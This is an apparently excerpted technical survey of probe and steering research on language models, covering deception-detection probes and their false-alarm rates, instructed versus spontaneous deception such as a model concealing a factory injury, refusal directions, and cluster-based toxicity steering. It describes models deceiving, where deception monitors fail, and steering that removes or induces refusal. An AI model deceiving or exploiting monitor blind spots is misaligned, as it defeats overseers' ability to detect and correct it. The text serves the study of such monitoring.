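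A single probe chosen on separate validation data gained only 0.032 over the generic one. This is a fairer estimate, but each candidate probe used only one pair of prompts. Natarajan and colleagues did not train one probe on all the types together, the comparison that would show whether deception needs several directions. Probes trained on part of a test dataset had an AUC of at least 0.993 on the rest of it for nine of the ten datasets, so a good direction existed for almost every dataset, but the original training data had not produced it.

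Two further checks suggest that the probes specialise to some extent. Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe on half of a dataset, and it also ranked first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. They report only ranks for this check, so the size of the gain on fresh data is unknown. They also generated a test set for each of the 16 types. The matching probe beat the generic one on 12 of these sets and ranked among the top three on 8, compared with about 3 by chance.

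Some of the 16 types probably belong to the same subclass, however. The probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies gave scores with an average correlation of 0.85. All the deception probes fell into four clusters, one of which contained only the probe for counterfeit evidence. Still, across 2,000 probes, the choice of prompts accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUC and the choice of facts for 2.5%. The result was similar in Llama 3.3 70B.

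### Instructed and spontaneous deception

Natarajan and colleagues trained their probes on models instructed to deceive, while a deployed model would more often deceive without being told to. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared the two kinds of deception in Llama-3.1-70B. For instructed deception, Luikham used the system prompt to tell the model to lie by fabrication or omission. For spontaneous deception, the prompt supplied only a motive. In one scenario, the model compiled a factory's safety logs, and an honest report of an injury would bring heavy fines. Another language model judged whether each answer was honest.

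Probes transferred better from spontaneous to instructed deception than the other way round. A probe trained on spontaneous deception was 98% accurate on instructed deception, averaging the accuracy on honest and deceptive answers. A probe trained on instructed deception was 89% accurate on spontaneous deception, compared with 93% for a probe trained on spontaneous deception itself. The 89% was for the best combination of layer and token positions, and accuracy was only 64% with the same positions five layers earlier. The asymmetry is probably partly because the instructed data is easy, since the explicit instruction to lie lets a probe separate the classes perfectly.

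The difference was much larger when the probes also had to identify the type of deception. The table shows how many examples of each type they classified correctly.

| Training data | Test data | Fabrication | Omission | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 100% | 92% | 94% |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 93% | 77% | 95% |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 16% | 39% | 99.5% |

A team that tested a probe only on instructed deception would see a perfect score and could then miss most spontaneous fabrication. At the layer used for probing, the instructed and spontaneous directions had a cosine of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with 0.01 for random directions, which suggests that they share a sizeable component. Luikham does not compare these cosines with a noise ceiling, so the true similarity may be higher.

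The instructed directions were usually better for steering. Adding the instructed fabrication direction to spontaneous prompts raised the average fabrication score from 6 to 85 out of 100, while adding the spontaneous direction raised it to 46. On prompts that told the model to fabricate, subtracting the instructed direction lowered the score from about 92 to 7, and subtracting the spontaneous one lowered it to 38. The exception was omission on spontaneous prompts, which the spontaneous direction was slightly better at both increasing and reducing.

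Detection and steering also worked best at different tokens. At the last token of the prompt, before the model began to answer, a probe for spontaneous deception was only 53% accurate, yet directions estimated at that token steered best. Subtracting the spontaneous omission direction estimated there reduced the omission score from 50 to 14, while subtracting the direction estimated from the response tokens raised it slightly, to 55.

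Label noise is one possible explanation. If the model's choice of whether to deceive depends partly on the words it samples later, the final label will not reliably reflect its state at the end of the prompt. Such errors would make a probe less accurate without changing the direction of the mean difference. The response tokens contain more evidence of deception, but some of it may result from the deceptive words already written and be useless for causing more of them. Luikham did not test this, and studied only one model.

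### False alarms from several probes

Suppose a monitor runs ten probes and raises an alarm when any of them exceeds its threshold. If each probe has a 1% false-positive rate and their errors are independent, the monitor raises a false alarm on

1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%

of honest responses. To keep the total at 1%, each probe can have a rate of only about 0.1%, which moves its threshold from 2.33 to 3.09 standard deviations above the honest average.

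The higher threshold reduces detection less when the probe separates its own kind of deception well. At a separation of 5 standard deviations, the share detected falls from 99.6% to 97%. At 4 it falls from 95% to 82%, and at 3 from 75% to 46%. A targeted probe therefore has to separate its own kind by at least 0.76 standard deviations more than a single broad probe does to detect more of that kind by itself.

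The gains that Natarajan and colleagues found are too small for this on average. If scores are normally distributed with equal variances, their best single probe's average AUC of 0.721 means that the average scores of deceptive and non-deceptive responses are 0.83 standard deviations apart. The targeted probes' average AUC of 0.797 means a separation of 1.18. At a 1% false-positive rate, these would detect about 7% and 12% of deceptive responses. If all 16 targeted probes ran at once with independent errors, keeping the overall false-positive rate at 1% would require setting each probe's threshold 3.23 standard deviations above the non-deceptive average. Each would then detect about 2% of the kind of deception it targets, though other probes would catch some of the rest. Targeted probes of this quality are useful mainly to someone who knows which kind of deception to expect and can run one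 probe alone.

Adding probes raises the total false alarm rate less when their errors are correlated. Ten probes whose scores on honest text had a correlation of 0.85, like those in the tightest cluster, would together falsely flag about 3.4% of honest responses at the original threshold. The total rate is at most the sum of the individual rates, whether or not the errors are independent (the union bound), so developers who don't know the correlations can use that sum as an upper limit.

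The bound holds only if the individual rates are accurate. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) applies it to a system that monitors several statistics for signs that a model is degrading. In the paper's simulation of 12 independent statistics, thresholds that produced no false alarms on two calibration series had individual false-positive rates between 4% and 58% on new data, and a combined rate of 98.5%. Running several probes therefore requires more honest examples as well as higher thresholds. A rate of 0.1% means one false alarm in 1,000 honest responses, so even a rough estimate takes about 10,000 honest responses.

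### Maximum, average or one balanced probe

Raising an alarm when any probe exceeds a common threshold amounts to taking the maximum of their scores. Another option is to average the scores. But the average of several linear scores is itself a linear score:

(w₁ᵀx + … + w_Kᵀx)/K = [(w₁ + … + w_K)/K]ᵀx

Averaging K probes is therefore another way to build one direction. If each w_k is the offset of a subclass, averaging gives the same probe as taking the mean difference on a dataset with equal numbers of each subclass. The two can differ if the probes come from logistic regression, or if the monitor turns scores into probabilities before averaging them.

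The table compares the rules at a total false-positive rate of 1%. The first row is the negation example, with one probe for affirmative statements and one for negated ones. The second row has ten kinds of deception with orthogonal offsets of length 6. In the third row, the ten offsets share a part of length 4, and each also has its own part of length 2. The last row tests the third row's probes on an eleventh kind of deception, which has the shared part and a new part of its own. All the clouds are round with standard deviation 1.

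| Case | Maximum | Average or one balanced probe |
|---|---|---|
| True statements, affirmative or negated | 30% | 75% |
| Ten unrelated kinds of deception | 99.8% | 33% |
| Ten related kinds | 96% | 96% |
| A new, related kind | 93% | 95% |

Taking the maximum of the probes' scores is clearly better only when the kinds are unrelated. It does badly on negation because each probe tends to give high scores to false statements of the other kind. For negation, it is better to check whether the statement contains one and then apply only the matching probe, which detects 99.6% of false statements. This works when the subclass is visible in the text, which is usually true of negation but not of the type of deception.

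Averaging is most useful when several probes measure the same thing with different noise. Suppose two probes each separate the classes by 2 standard deviations, with independent errors. At a total false-positive rate of 1%, one probe detects 37% of the positives, the maximum of the two scores detects 49%, and their average detects 69%.

Some published monitors average multiple scores. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trains a probe for deception and sabotage at each layer and averages the scores from the layers that fit the training data well enough. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) sends the examples with the least certain probe scores to a more compute-intensive monitor. Averaging the two scores consistently worked better than taking their maximum or keeping only the second monitor's score. Both systems average scores for the same concept, so these results are not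 evidence for averaging probes for different kinds of deception.

### The case for one broad probe

A monitor with only targeted probes has no probe for kinds of deception that its designers did not foresee. A broad probe might detect them through features they share with the known kinds. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained one linear probe on more than 40 datasets and found that it transferred to new tasks better than probes trained on one dataset. They take this as support for a universal truthfulness direction.

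Ying and colleagues' results show the limit of this argument. Their joint probe worked on sycophantic lies when its training data included such lies. When they trained it on four types of truth instead, its AUC on sycophantic lies was 0.62 in the chat version of Llama 70B and 0.59 in the 8B chat version. It was 0.74 in the base models, which have not been trained as assistants. Assistant training may therefore weaken the part that known and unknown kinds of deception share. Ying and colleagues recommend training probes on the most diverse data available, but warn that the probes may still miss new kinds of deception.

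One way to estimate this risk is to leave out each known kind of deception in turn, train on the rest and test on the missing kind. A random split can't do this, because every kind then appears in the training data. The test also isn't hard if a closely related kind stays in the training data. Given the correlations that Natarajan and colleagues found, it would be better to leave out a whole cluster, such as evasion, exaggeration and white lies together.

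A monitor can also combine a broad probe with targeted ones without dividing the false alarms equally. If the broad probe is allowed a false-positive rate of 0.5% and ten targeted probes are allowed 0.05% each, the total is at most 1% by the union bound. The broad probe's threshold rises only from 2.33 to 2.58, so at a separation of 4 it still detects 92% of deceptive responses instead of 95%. The targeted probes need a threshold of 3.29, so they are worth running only for kinds of deception that they separate very well and the broad probe misses.

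## Whether distinct refusal directions have distinct effects

Language models refuse for different reasons. A model may decline to help with a crime, say that it cannot see an attached picture, or ask what an incomplete question means. In results so far, these kinds of refusal have different directions, but strong steering along nearly any of these directions makes a model refuse almost everything.

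### From one direction to a cone

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) gave the simplest account of refusal in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They computed the difference between mean activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions at every layer and several token positions, then used separate prompts to choose the most effective vector. In each of 13 open chat models, with up to 72 billion parameters, they found one direction that they called necessary and sufficient for refusal. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

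Arditi and colleagues described their result as an existence proof. Finding one effective direction doesn't rule out others. They also noted that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal, and the yoga answer fits that reading.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for others by optimising vectors for their effect on the model's answers, without averaging activations. They found concept cones, which are sets of directions that all control refusal. A cone contains every vector of the form

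r = λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ_i ≥ 0 and at least one above zero

where the b_i have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The λ_i cannot be negative because reversing a direction would tend to reverse its effect. Wollschläger and colleagues sampled 256 directions from each cone and found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. The weakest directions became less effective as the number of dimensions grew, though more slowly in larger models.

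A single mechanism can produce a cone of refusal directions. If later layers trigger refusal based on one linear score, βᵀx, and β is the sum of five orthogonal basis vectors, then adding any direction in their cone raises the score. A single score would also explain why the weakest directions got worse. The squared cosines between β and N orthogonal directions add up to at most 1, so the smallest cosine is at most 1/√N, which falls as N grows and is 0.45 for five directions.

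Orthogonal directions can also interact, because an edit along one changes what later layers compute. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore introduced a stricter condition, calling two directions representationally independent if removing either one leaves the cosine between the activations and the other unchanged at every layer. They found several directions that nearly met this condition and still affected refusal much more than random vectors did, although each new direction had a weaker effect than the last.

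This is better evidence for separate mechanisms than orthogonality is. But the condition compares only the two directions themselves, so both could contribute to the same decision later. Wollschläger and colleagues also acknowledge that they optimised all the directions to produce the same target responses, which may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

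Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, started from different reasons for refusing. They collected prompts for 11 categories:

- six concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech, crime and unqualified professional advice
- two concern the model's limits, such as requests that treat it as a person ("humanizing") or need abilities it lacks ("unsupported")
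- two concern requests that are incomplete or have no determinate answer
- one contains harmless prompts that sound dangerous, paired with ordinary ones, to study unnecessary refusals.

For each category, they took the difference in mean activations between 32 prompts that call for refusal and 32 harmless ones, measured just before the model responds. They did this in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B.

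In Gemma, the cosines between directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, but ranged from −0.06 to 0.92. The directions for hate speech and crime were the most similar, and those for incomplete requests and unnecessary refusals were the least similar. The directions formed two clusters, one for safety and content policy and the other for the model's limits and unclear requests.

Joad and colleagues then steered each model along each direction and tested it on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each kind. Every direction except the one for incomplete requests made every model refuse at least 88% of the harmful prompts and 85% of the harmless ones. The direction for incomplete requests had nearly as much effect in Gemma, less in Llama, and almost none in Qwen. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act as one control knob, with nearly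 the same trade-off between refusing harmful and harmless requests.

Steering Gemma along different directions produces refusals with different reasons. When the prompt asked how to steal money from an old lady, the reason given under the general safety direction was that stealing was illegal and immoral. Under the humanizing direction, it was that Gemma was an AI and couldn't act in the real world. Under the direction for incomplete requests, it was that Gemma didn't understand.

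To explain why the refusal rates were so similar, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to break activations down into learned features. For each category, they ranked 16,384 features by how much more often each was active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. Steering with the average direction of the top ten features also raised both refusal rates, while randomly chosen features had much weaker effects. At layer 20 of Gemma, 893 features were in the top 1,000 for all 11 categories. Joad and colleagues describe these as a shared core, with a smaller number of features specific to certain subjects or styles of refusal.

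The figure of 893 probably overstates the core. Most features are inactive on any one token, so far fewer than 1,000 features may be more active on refusals. Features with a difference of zero would then fill the rest of each list, and if the software always ordered ties the same way, the lists would overlap for that reason alone. Shared features can also have different meanings on different kinds of prompt. A language model labelled one of them "malware and doxxing requests" on crime prompts, but on unsupported requests it labelled the same feature as being about transcribing attached media. The steering result with ten features is better evidence of something shared.

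When Joad and colleagues and Wollschläger and colleagues tried to remove refusal by intervening on one direction, some refusals often remained. This also suggests that refusal has more than one component.

### How different vectors can have the same effect

If later layers compute refusal from a linear score βᵀx, like the one in Belrose's theorem, then adding any vector with a positive component along β raises that score.

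Suppose the first coordinate of an activation determines whether the model refuses, and the second determines the reason it gives, with positive values for safety and negative ones for inability. The vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) have a cosine of −0.28, so they are more than 90° apart. Adding either vector raises the first coordinate by 0.6 per unit of strength, but the first vector pushes the stated reason toward safety and the second pushes it toward inability.

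The 11 directions in Gemma could work this way. According to the cosines that Joad and colleagues list, the average of these directions, each first scaled to length 1, has a cosine of at least 0.57 with every one of them. A single score along that average would respond to all 11.

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, found more direct evidence that different refusal vectors act through the same parts of the model. They computed refusal vectors by three methods, including the mean difference, and the vectors had cosines of only 0.10 to 0.42 with each other. For each vector, they looked for a circuit, a small set of connections between the model's components that carries most of the steering effect. About 10% of the connections reproduced 85% of the effect. Circuits for different vectors overlapped by roughly 90% or more, and a circuit found with one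 vector also worked for the others. Random circuits of twice the size reproduced less than 10% of the effect. But all three vectors came from the same contrast between harmful and harmless requests, so this doesn't show that refusals about missing information use the same circuit.

Distinct directions may also have similar effects outside refusal. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) studies vectors that make a model's written reasoning a more faithful account of how it reached its answer. It reports that in Gemma 3 12B, a vector trained on one benchmark worked on another, although it did not align with the vector trained on the second benchmark. However, the first vector came from a very early layer, which may account for the low cosine similarity between the two.

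### Steering vectors are not unique

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, prove that a vector's effect does not determine the vector. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the model's output scores with respect to the activation. For small α, adding αv changes the outputs by about αJv. If some nonzero vector n satisfies Jn = 0, then

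J(v + cn) = Jv

for every number c, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect.

The algebra is sound, but it relies on a linear approximation and assumes that some nonzero n satisfies Jn = 0. J also changes from prompt to prompt, so two vectors are interchangeable on all prompts only if the same n satisfies Jn = 0 for every prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the number of such directions from how activations varied over 200 prompts, not from J itself. Two hundred activations can vary in at most 199 dimensions, so most of the space would appear unused in any model of this size.

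Their steering experiments support a weaker claim. When they added random vectors orthogonal to v, the text's scores on five traits, including formality and politeness, changed by less than 0.2 standard deviations on average. In a separate test, adding vectors as long as v shifted the output scores 54% to 105% as much as steering with v alone did. The added vectors therefore changed what the model computed, even if a trait classifier might not detect the change.

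A coarser measure makes vectors even harder to tell apart. If we record only one linear refusal score with weights β, adding any n with βᵀn = 0 to a vector leaves its score unchanged, and such n span all but one dimension of the space. We therefore can't infer from either equal refusal rates or a low cosine whether two vectors work through one mechanism or two.

### Noise, shared negatives and topic

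Sampling noise is not the main reason the directions for different types of refusal differ, even with 32 prompts per class. When Joad and colleagues re-estimated directions from repeated samples of the same category, the average cosines were between 0.96 and 0.99. Some of these figures are a little too high because the samples overlapped. For instance, there were only 50 hate-speech prompts, so two samples of 32 would share about 20. But the same-category cosines would have to be far lower for noise to explain cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 between categories.

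Ten of the 11 directions used harmless prompts from the same dataset, WildGuardMix, which is a problem for the claim that the directions have a common core. If those prompts have an unusual style, all ten directions will include the difference between that style and that of the other datasets. This would make the directions more alike, so it can't explain their low cosine similarities, but it could produce part of the shared component.

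Differences in topic could make the refusal directions look less alike. Joad and colleagues sorted the prompts into 18 topics and found that each of the 11 categories covered many of them, with politics and law appearing in every category. The categories therefore don't each have a separate topic, but topic could still affect the directions because a mean difference also depends on how common each topic is within a category.

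They tested this further by rewriting prompts to keep the topic but invite a different kind of refusal. They rebuilt the direction, steered Gemma with it and counted how many of 50 responses gave the intended reason for refusing. When they rewrote safety prompts to invite refusals about the model's limits, the count rose from 6 without steering to 26 with it. Two other rewrites of safety prompts had no clear effect. Three rewrites towards safety raised the count from 26 to between 30 and 33, which could easily be chance. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions mainly track the reason for refusing, but only one of the six tests strongly supports this.

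In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) controlled for both topic and negatives. They wrote 213 sets of four prompts with the same topic and similar wording. Each set has a question the model lacks the knowledge to answer, a request it should refuse for safety, and an acceptable version of each. They estimated each refusal direction against its own acceptable prompts. In six models, the cosine between the two directions was 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where it was highest.

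In Joad and colleagues' data, the general safety direction had cosines of only 0.13 to 0.31 with the four directions for the model's limits and unclear requests. The comparison is loose because the models, layers and kinds of refusal differ, but it suggests that differences between datasets lowered some of the cosines in the 11-category study, and that shared negatives don't fully explain the common component.

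Son and colleagues also report that each direction has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 onto the line midway between the two. This projection equals √((1 + c)/2), where c is the cosine between the directions, and would be 0.71 even if they were orthogonal. It therefore adds no evidence beyond the cosine.

Son and colleagues' probes trained on safety refusals were 80% to 86% accurate on knowledge refusals, but those trained on knowledge refusals were only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals. The parts specific to each type diverged sharply in the last few layers. They infer that the model computes the decision to refuse first and the reason for it afterwards.

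### Strong steering and coarse measures

Very strong steering can hide real differences between directions. Suppose the log-odds of refusal start at −3, and one direction raises them by 6 and another by 10. The model then refuses 95% of the time with the first direction and 99.9% with the second, so their effects look the same. At a third of the strength, the rates are 27% and 58%.

Joad and colleagues' main comparison has this problem, because Gemma refused at least 93% of harmless prompts at the chosen strength. They also tested lower strengths and acknowledge that the directions remain distinguishable at those strengths. The table shows seven of Gemma's 11 directions. Its last column gives the most common reason in a separate test on 25 harmful prompts per direction.

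| Direction | Cosine with crime direction | Harmless refused, strength 10 | Strength 60 | Strength 100 | Most common reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 1.00 | 22% | 100% | 100% | Safety (88%) |
| General safety | 0.73 | 25% | 99% | 100% | Safety (100%) |
| Unnecessary refusal | 0.72 | 24% | 96% | 98% | Safety (60%) |
| Indeterminate | 0.57 | 22% | 71% | 90% | Inability (92%) |
| Unsupported | 0.48 | 22% | 69% | 96% | Inability (100%) |
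| Humanizing | 0.41 | 24% | 66% | 97% | Inability (100%) |
| Incomplete | 0.40 | 20% | 47% | 88% | Unclear request (76%) |

At strength 60, the directions rank in the same order by refusals of harmless prompts as by cosine with the crime direction. We would expect this if a single refusal score lay close to the crime direction and the other directions moved that score less per unit of strength. I chose this comparison after seeing the data, so it is only suggestive.

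The results at strength 10 support a shared knob better than the main comparison does. Every direction led Gemma to refuse 89% to 97% of harmful prompts and 20% to 29% of harmless ones. The second range is puzzling because the unsteered model should refuse 50% of those harmless prompts. Above strength 10, refusals of harmful prompts also had little room to rise, so results at higher strengths are little help in judging the trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones. Other directions can give a better trade-off. On XSTest, a benchmark for unnecessary refusals, Wollschläger and colleagues' optimised directions led models to refuse more harmful prompts than the mean difference did at the same rate of refusing harmless ones.

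The refusal rate also depends on what counts as a refusal. Joad and colleagues used an automatic classifier, which matched human labels on 96% of the responses that three annotators agreed about. The annotators disagreed on about 11% of responses, including some requests for clarification that the classifier counted as refusals. The direction for incomplete requests often makes the model say that it doesn't understand. Counting that answer as the same outcome as a safety refusal makes this direction look more like the safety direction.

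*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) shows that checking only whether a response opens like a refusal can miss what the model does next. In a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, steering along each of three directions, between 50 and 81 degrees apart, turned most wrong answers into responses that opened like refusals. Only about a third of these responses went on to refuse. Forcing the model to start with the same opening words, without steering, gave the same proportion.

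The refusal reasons in the table are the clearest sign that the directions have distinct effects, but the reasons differ less in other models. In Llama, safety was the most common reason for nine of the 11 directions, including the humanizing one. A developer who wants a model to say that a picture is missing, rather than that the request is harmful, would therefore have to check the wording of its refusals as well as how many there are.

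## Steering with a separate displacement for each cluster

If different kinds of toxic text occupy different regions of activation space, a steering method could give each activation a displacement that depends on its region. CHaRS and IDEEA do this with clusters, while Curveball steering moves activations along a curve. All three methods are from 2026 and did better than their main baselines on many tests, but few of those tests included a well-tuned mean difference as a baseline. In the most thorough comparison, a nearly constant vector achieved a good part of the gain.

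### How CHaRS builds its displacements

CHaRS is the method that Abdullaev and colleagues built on their mixture model of the two classes. To make text less toxic, it works as follows:

1. **Cluster.** k-means divides the toxic activations into K clusters, with centres a_i and shares p_i, and the non-toxic activations into K clusters, with centres b_j and shares q_j.
2. **Match.** A transport plan P specifies how much of each toxic cluster goes to each non-toxic one. Row i of P must add up to p_i and column j to q_j. Among all such plans, CHaRS chooses the one that minimises Σ P_ij |a_i − b_j|² + ε Σ P_ij log P_ij. The first term favours short moves. The second is an entropy term, which spreads each toxic cluster over several non-toxic ones, more widely as ε increases.
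3. **Compute displacements.** Each toxic cluster moves from its centre to the average of the centres it is matched with, so D_i = (1/p_i) Σ_j P_ij b_j − a_i.
4. **Mix.** An activation x receives the push d(x) = Σ w_i(x) D_i. The routing weights w_i(x) add up to 1 and are proportional to p_i exp(−|x − a_i|² / (σh(x))), where h(x) is the median squared distance from x to the toxic centres. The bandwidth σ controls how strongly the weights favour nearby clusters.

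Steering then replaces x with x + αd(x). With one cluster per class, d(x) is −δ for every activation. Unlike the transport map between two Gaussians, CHaRS does not stretch or shrink anything, because it assumes that matched clusters have equal covariances.

In the toxicity example, suppose the neutral comments form one cluster at the origin. The displacements are then (−5, 0) for insults, (−5, 4) for identity attacks and (0, −4) for threats. The table shows how far each subclass mean ends up from the neutral mean when α = 1.

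| Subclass | Before steering | Subtracting δ | CHaRS, σ = 1 | CHaRS, σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 5.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Identity attacks | 6.4 | 4.1 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| Threats | 4.0 | 5.7 | 3.6 | 0.0 |

At σ = 1, the insult displacement still has half the weight at the threat mean, because insults are three times as common as threats. At σ = 0.1, each subclass mean gets almost exactly its own displacement.

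### Toxicity results against Linear-AcT

Abdullaev and colleagues tested CHaRS on 1,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of partial sentences that models may continue with toxic text. They steered every layer in turn, fitting each layer's map after steering the layers before it. Their baseline was the coordinate-by-coordinate map Linear-AcT. A classifier labelled these shares of the continuations toxic:

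| Model | No steering | Linear-AcT | CHaRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.93% | 0.67% | 0.53% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.80% | 1.93% | 1.23% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.43% | 1.80% | 1.03% |

Toxicity was also lower with CHaRS on all three models when a language model judged the outputs. On Llama, for example, the share judged toxic was 4.8% with CHaRS and 7.7% with Linear-AcT.

The gain on Gemma is small, about five toxic texts per thousand instead of about seven. CHaRS also disturbed the models slightly more than Linear-AcT did, raising perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, by a further 2% to 6% on Wikipedia sentences. Some of the gain could therefore come from stronger steering.

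The larger gap is that the toxicity experiments did not compare CHaRS with the mean difference, as Makarov (2026) points out in *One Vector or Many?*. Linear-AcT has a simpler version, Mean-AcT, which adds the mean difference at every layer. Makarov notes that Mean-AcT had 0.54% toxicity on Gemma 2 2B in the original AcT experiments, almost the same as the 0.53% for CHaRS, though the two figures come from different studies.

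### The displacements average to the mean difference

Makarov proved an identity that limits how far CHaRS can depart from mean-difference steering. Weight each displacement by its cluster's share and add them up:

Σ p_i D_i = Σ_i Σ_j P_ij b_j − Σ p_i a_i

Column j of the plan adds up to q_j, so the double sum equals Σ q_j b_j. Each centre is the mean of its cluster, so weighting the centres by their clusters' shares gives the class mean. The two sums are therefore μ₋ and μ₊, and

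Σ p_i D_i = μ₋ − μ₊ = −δ

The proof uses only the row and column totals of the plan, so even a random matching of clusters would give the same result. In the toxicity example, 0.6·(−5, 0) + 0.2·(−5, 4) + 0.2·(0, −4) = (−4, 0), which is −δ.

Subtracting the identity from the formula for the push gives

d(x) − (−δ) = Σ (w_i(x) − p_i) D_i

If an activation's routing weights w_i(x) equal the cluster shares p_i, a clustered map therefore pushes it by −δ, just as the mean difference does, regardless of the clusters or the plan. More generally, let t be half the sum of |w_i(x) − p_i|. Since the weights and the shares both add up to 1, the push differs from −δ by at most t times the largest distance between any two displacements.

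A variant called CHaRS-PCT splits the displacements between pairs of clusters into their weighted average and the principal components of their variation, then keeps the average and only the leading components. The weighted average is again −δ, so the variant amounts to mean-difference steering with a few corrections. It did about as well as full CHaRS, with toxicity rates of 0.57%, 1.17% and 1.07% on the three models.

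### Why the default settings barely route

The released CHaRS code for toxicity averages the activations in each comment before clustering, and uses four clusters per class and σ = 1. Makarov measured the routing weights with these settings in Gemma 2 2B and IBM's Granite 3.1 2B. For a typical token, t was only 1.6% to 2.6%. The average push differed from −δ by 0.7% to 2.7% of its length.

This happens because averages over whole comments lie close together, while the activation of a single token lies far from all of them. The typical token was 1.8 to 3.6 times as far from the toxic mean as the two most distant centres were from each other. All four centres were therefore nearly the same distance from the token, and the largest of the four exponential factors was only 1.11 to 1.29 times the smallest.

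High dimensionality can have the same effect even with real subclasses and correct centres. If we add 4,000 irrelevant coordinates with variance 1 to the toxicity example, a typical threat has a squared distance of about 4,000 from the threat centre, 4,041 from the insult centre and 4,089 from the identity-attack centre. At σ = 1, the exponential factors differ by only about 2%, so the threat receives almost exactly −δ and moves away from the neutral mean. Mixture discriminant analysis would still identify nearly every threat, because its subclass probabilities scale distances by the variance within a cluster rather than by the median distance.

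A smaller bandwidth allows sharper routing. At least half the centres are no further from x than the median distance. Among those centres, the largest exponential factor is at most e^{1/σ} times the smallest, which is about 2.7 times at σ = 1 and 22,000 times at σ = 0.1.

### Eight equivalence tests

To test whether the small differences affected the generated text, Makarov first steered a single layer halfway through each model. At strength 2, default CHaRS produced the same continuation as the mean difference for 54% of the prompts on Gemma and 46% on Granite. The toxicity of the two methods' continuations did not differ significantly at any of the three strengths tested.

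A non-significant difference may only reflect too little data, so Makarov also ran equivalence tests. The tests compared CHaRS with Mean-AcT on 3,000 prompts that were already fairly toxic, using the CHaRS code at every layer. Makarov counted two methods as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for their relative difference lay within ±10% for toxicity and ±2% for perplexity. He fixed these margins before the run but did not register them publicly. The table shows CHaRS relative to Mean-AcT, with the intervals in brackets.

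| Model | Strength | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.5 | −1.6% (−5.0 to +1.9) | −0.1% (−0.6 to +0.4) |
| Gemma | 1 | −0.8% (−5.6 to +3.9) | −0.3% (−0.9 to +0.3) |
| Granite | 0.5 | +3.1% (−0.1 to +6.3) | −0.2% (−0.9 to +0.4) |
| Granite | 1 | +1.2% (−3.1 to +5.7) | +0.2% (−0.6 to +0.9) |

All eight tests found equivalence. This is strong evidence that the default clusters add nothing useful on these two models, especially since the identity and the measured routing weights predict the same result.

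Makarov did not test Llama or Qwen, so the re-test does not refute the larger gains on those models. Makarov also fitted each method only once and always chose the most likely next token, whereas the original evaluation sampled tokens. The set-up may differ from the original in other ways too, because steering every layer of Gemma raised perplexity 3 to 17 times as much as in published results, though those results used different text.

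The result also depends on averaging each comment's activations. When Makarov instead fitted the maps to each comment's last token and steered one layer, toxicity on Granite at strength 3 was 34% lower with the default settings than with the mean difference. On Gemma the difference was 10% and not significant.

### A sharper map with 32 clusters

The identity suggests how to build a map that departs from the mean difference. Makarov clustered the activations of individual tokens, about 30,000 per class, into 32 groups. The new map used σ = 0.1 and a much smaller ε, so that each toxic cluster was mapped to about two non-toxic ones. The routing was still fairly soft, with a token's largest weight averaging about a third.

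The table compares this map with the mean difference at one layer. Toxicity is the average probability of toxicity from a classifier called toxic-bert.

| Model | No steering | Mean difference, strength 3 | 32-cluster map, strength 3 | Reduction relative to mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.167 | 0.025 | 0.015 | 39% |
| Granite | 0.213 | 0.050 | 0.020 | 61% |

Across three random starts of k-means, the reduction was 37% to 39% on Gemma and 51% to 61% on Granite. At strength 2, it was 16% on Gemma and 29% on Granite, and at strength 1 there was no significant difference. The advantage therefore appears only with strong steering, when steering with the mean difference has already removed most of the toxicity.

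At the same strength, the map produces less fluent text than the mean difference. On Granite at strength 3, the median perplexity of its continuations was 17% higher. The mean difference can match the map's lower toxicity if its strength is raised to about 3.7 on Gemma and 4.4 on Granite, but its text is then the less fluent of the two. When Makarov compared them at equal toxicity, the map's perplexity was 7% lower on Gemma and 12.5% lower on Granite. This comparison is fairer than one at equal strength, because the mean difference needs more strength to reduce toxicity by the same amount.

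The measured reduction depends on the classifier, particularly for Gemma. The maps and toxic-bert were trained on the same collection of comments, so the maps may remove exactly what toxic-bert detects. With a classifier trained on offensive tweets, the reduction was 9% on Gemma and 18% on Granite. With a third classifier, built to detect implicit hate, it was 56% on Granite and 21% on Gemma, but the Gemma result was not statistically significant.

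The map did not help every prompt. Compared with the mean difference at strength 2 on Granite, it lowered the toxicity score by more than 0.05 on 10% of prompts and raised it by more than 0.05 on 7%. On Gemma, the shares were 6% and 4.5%.

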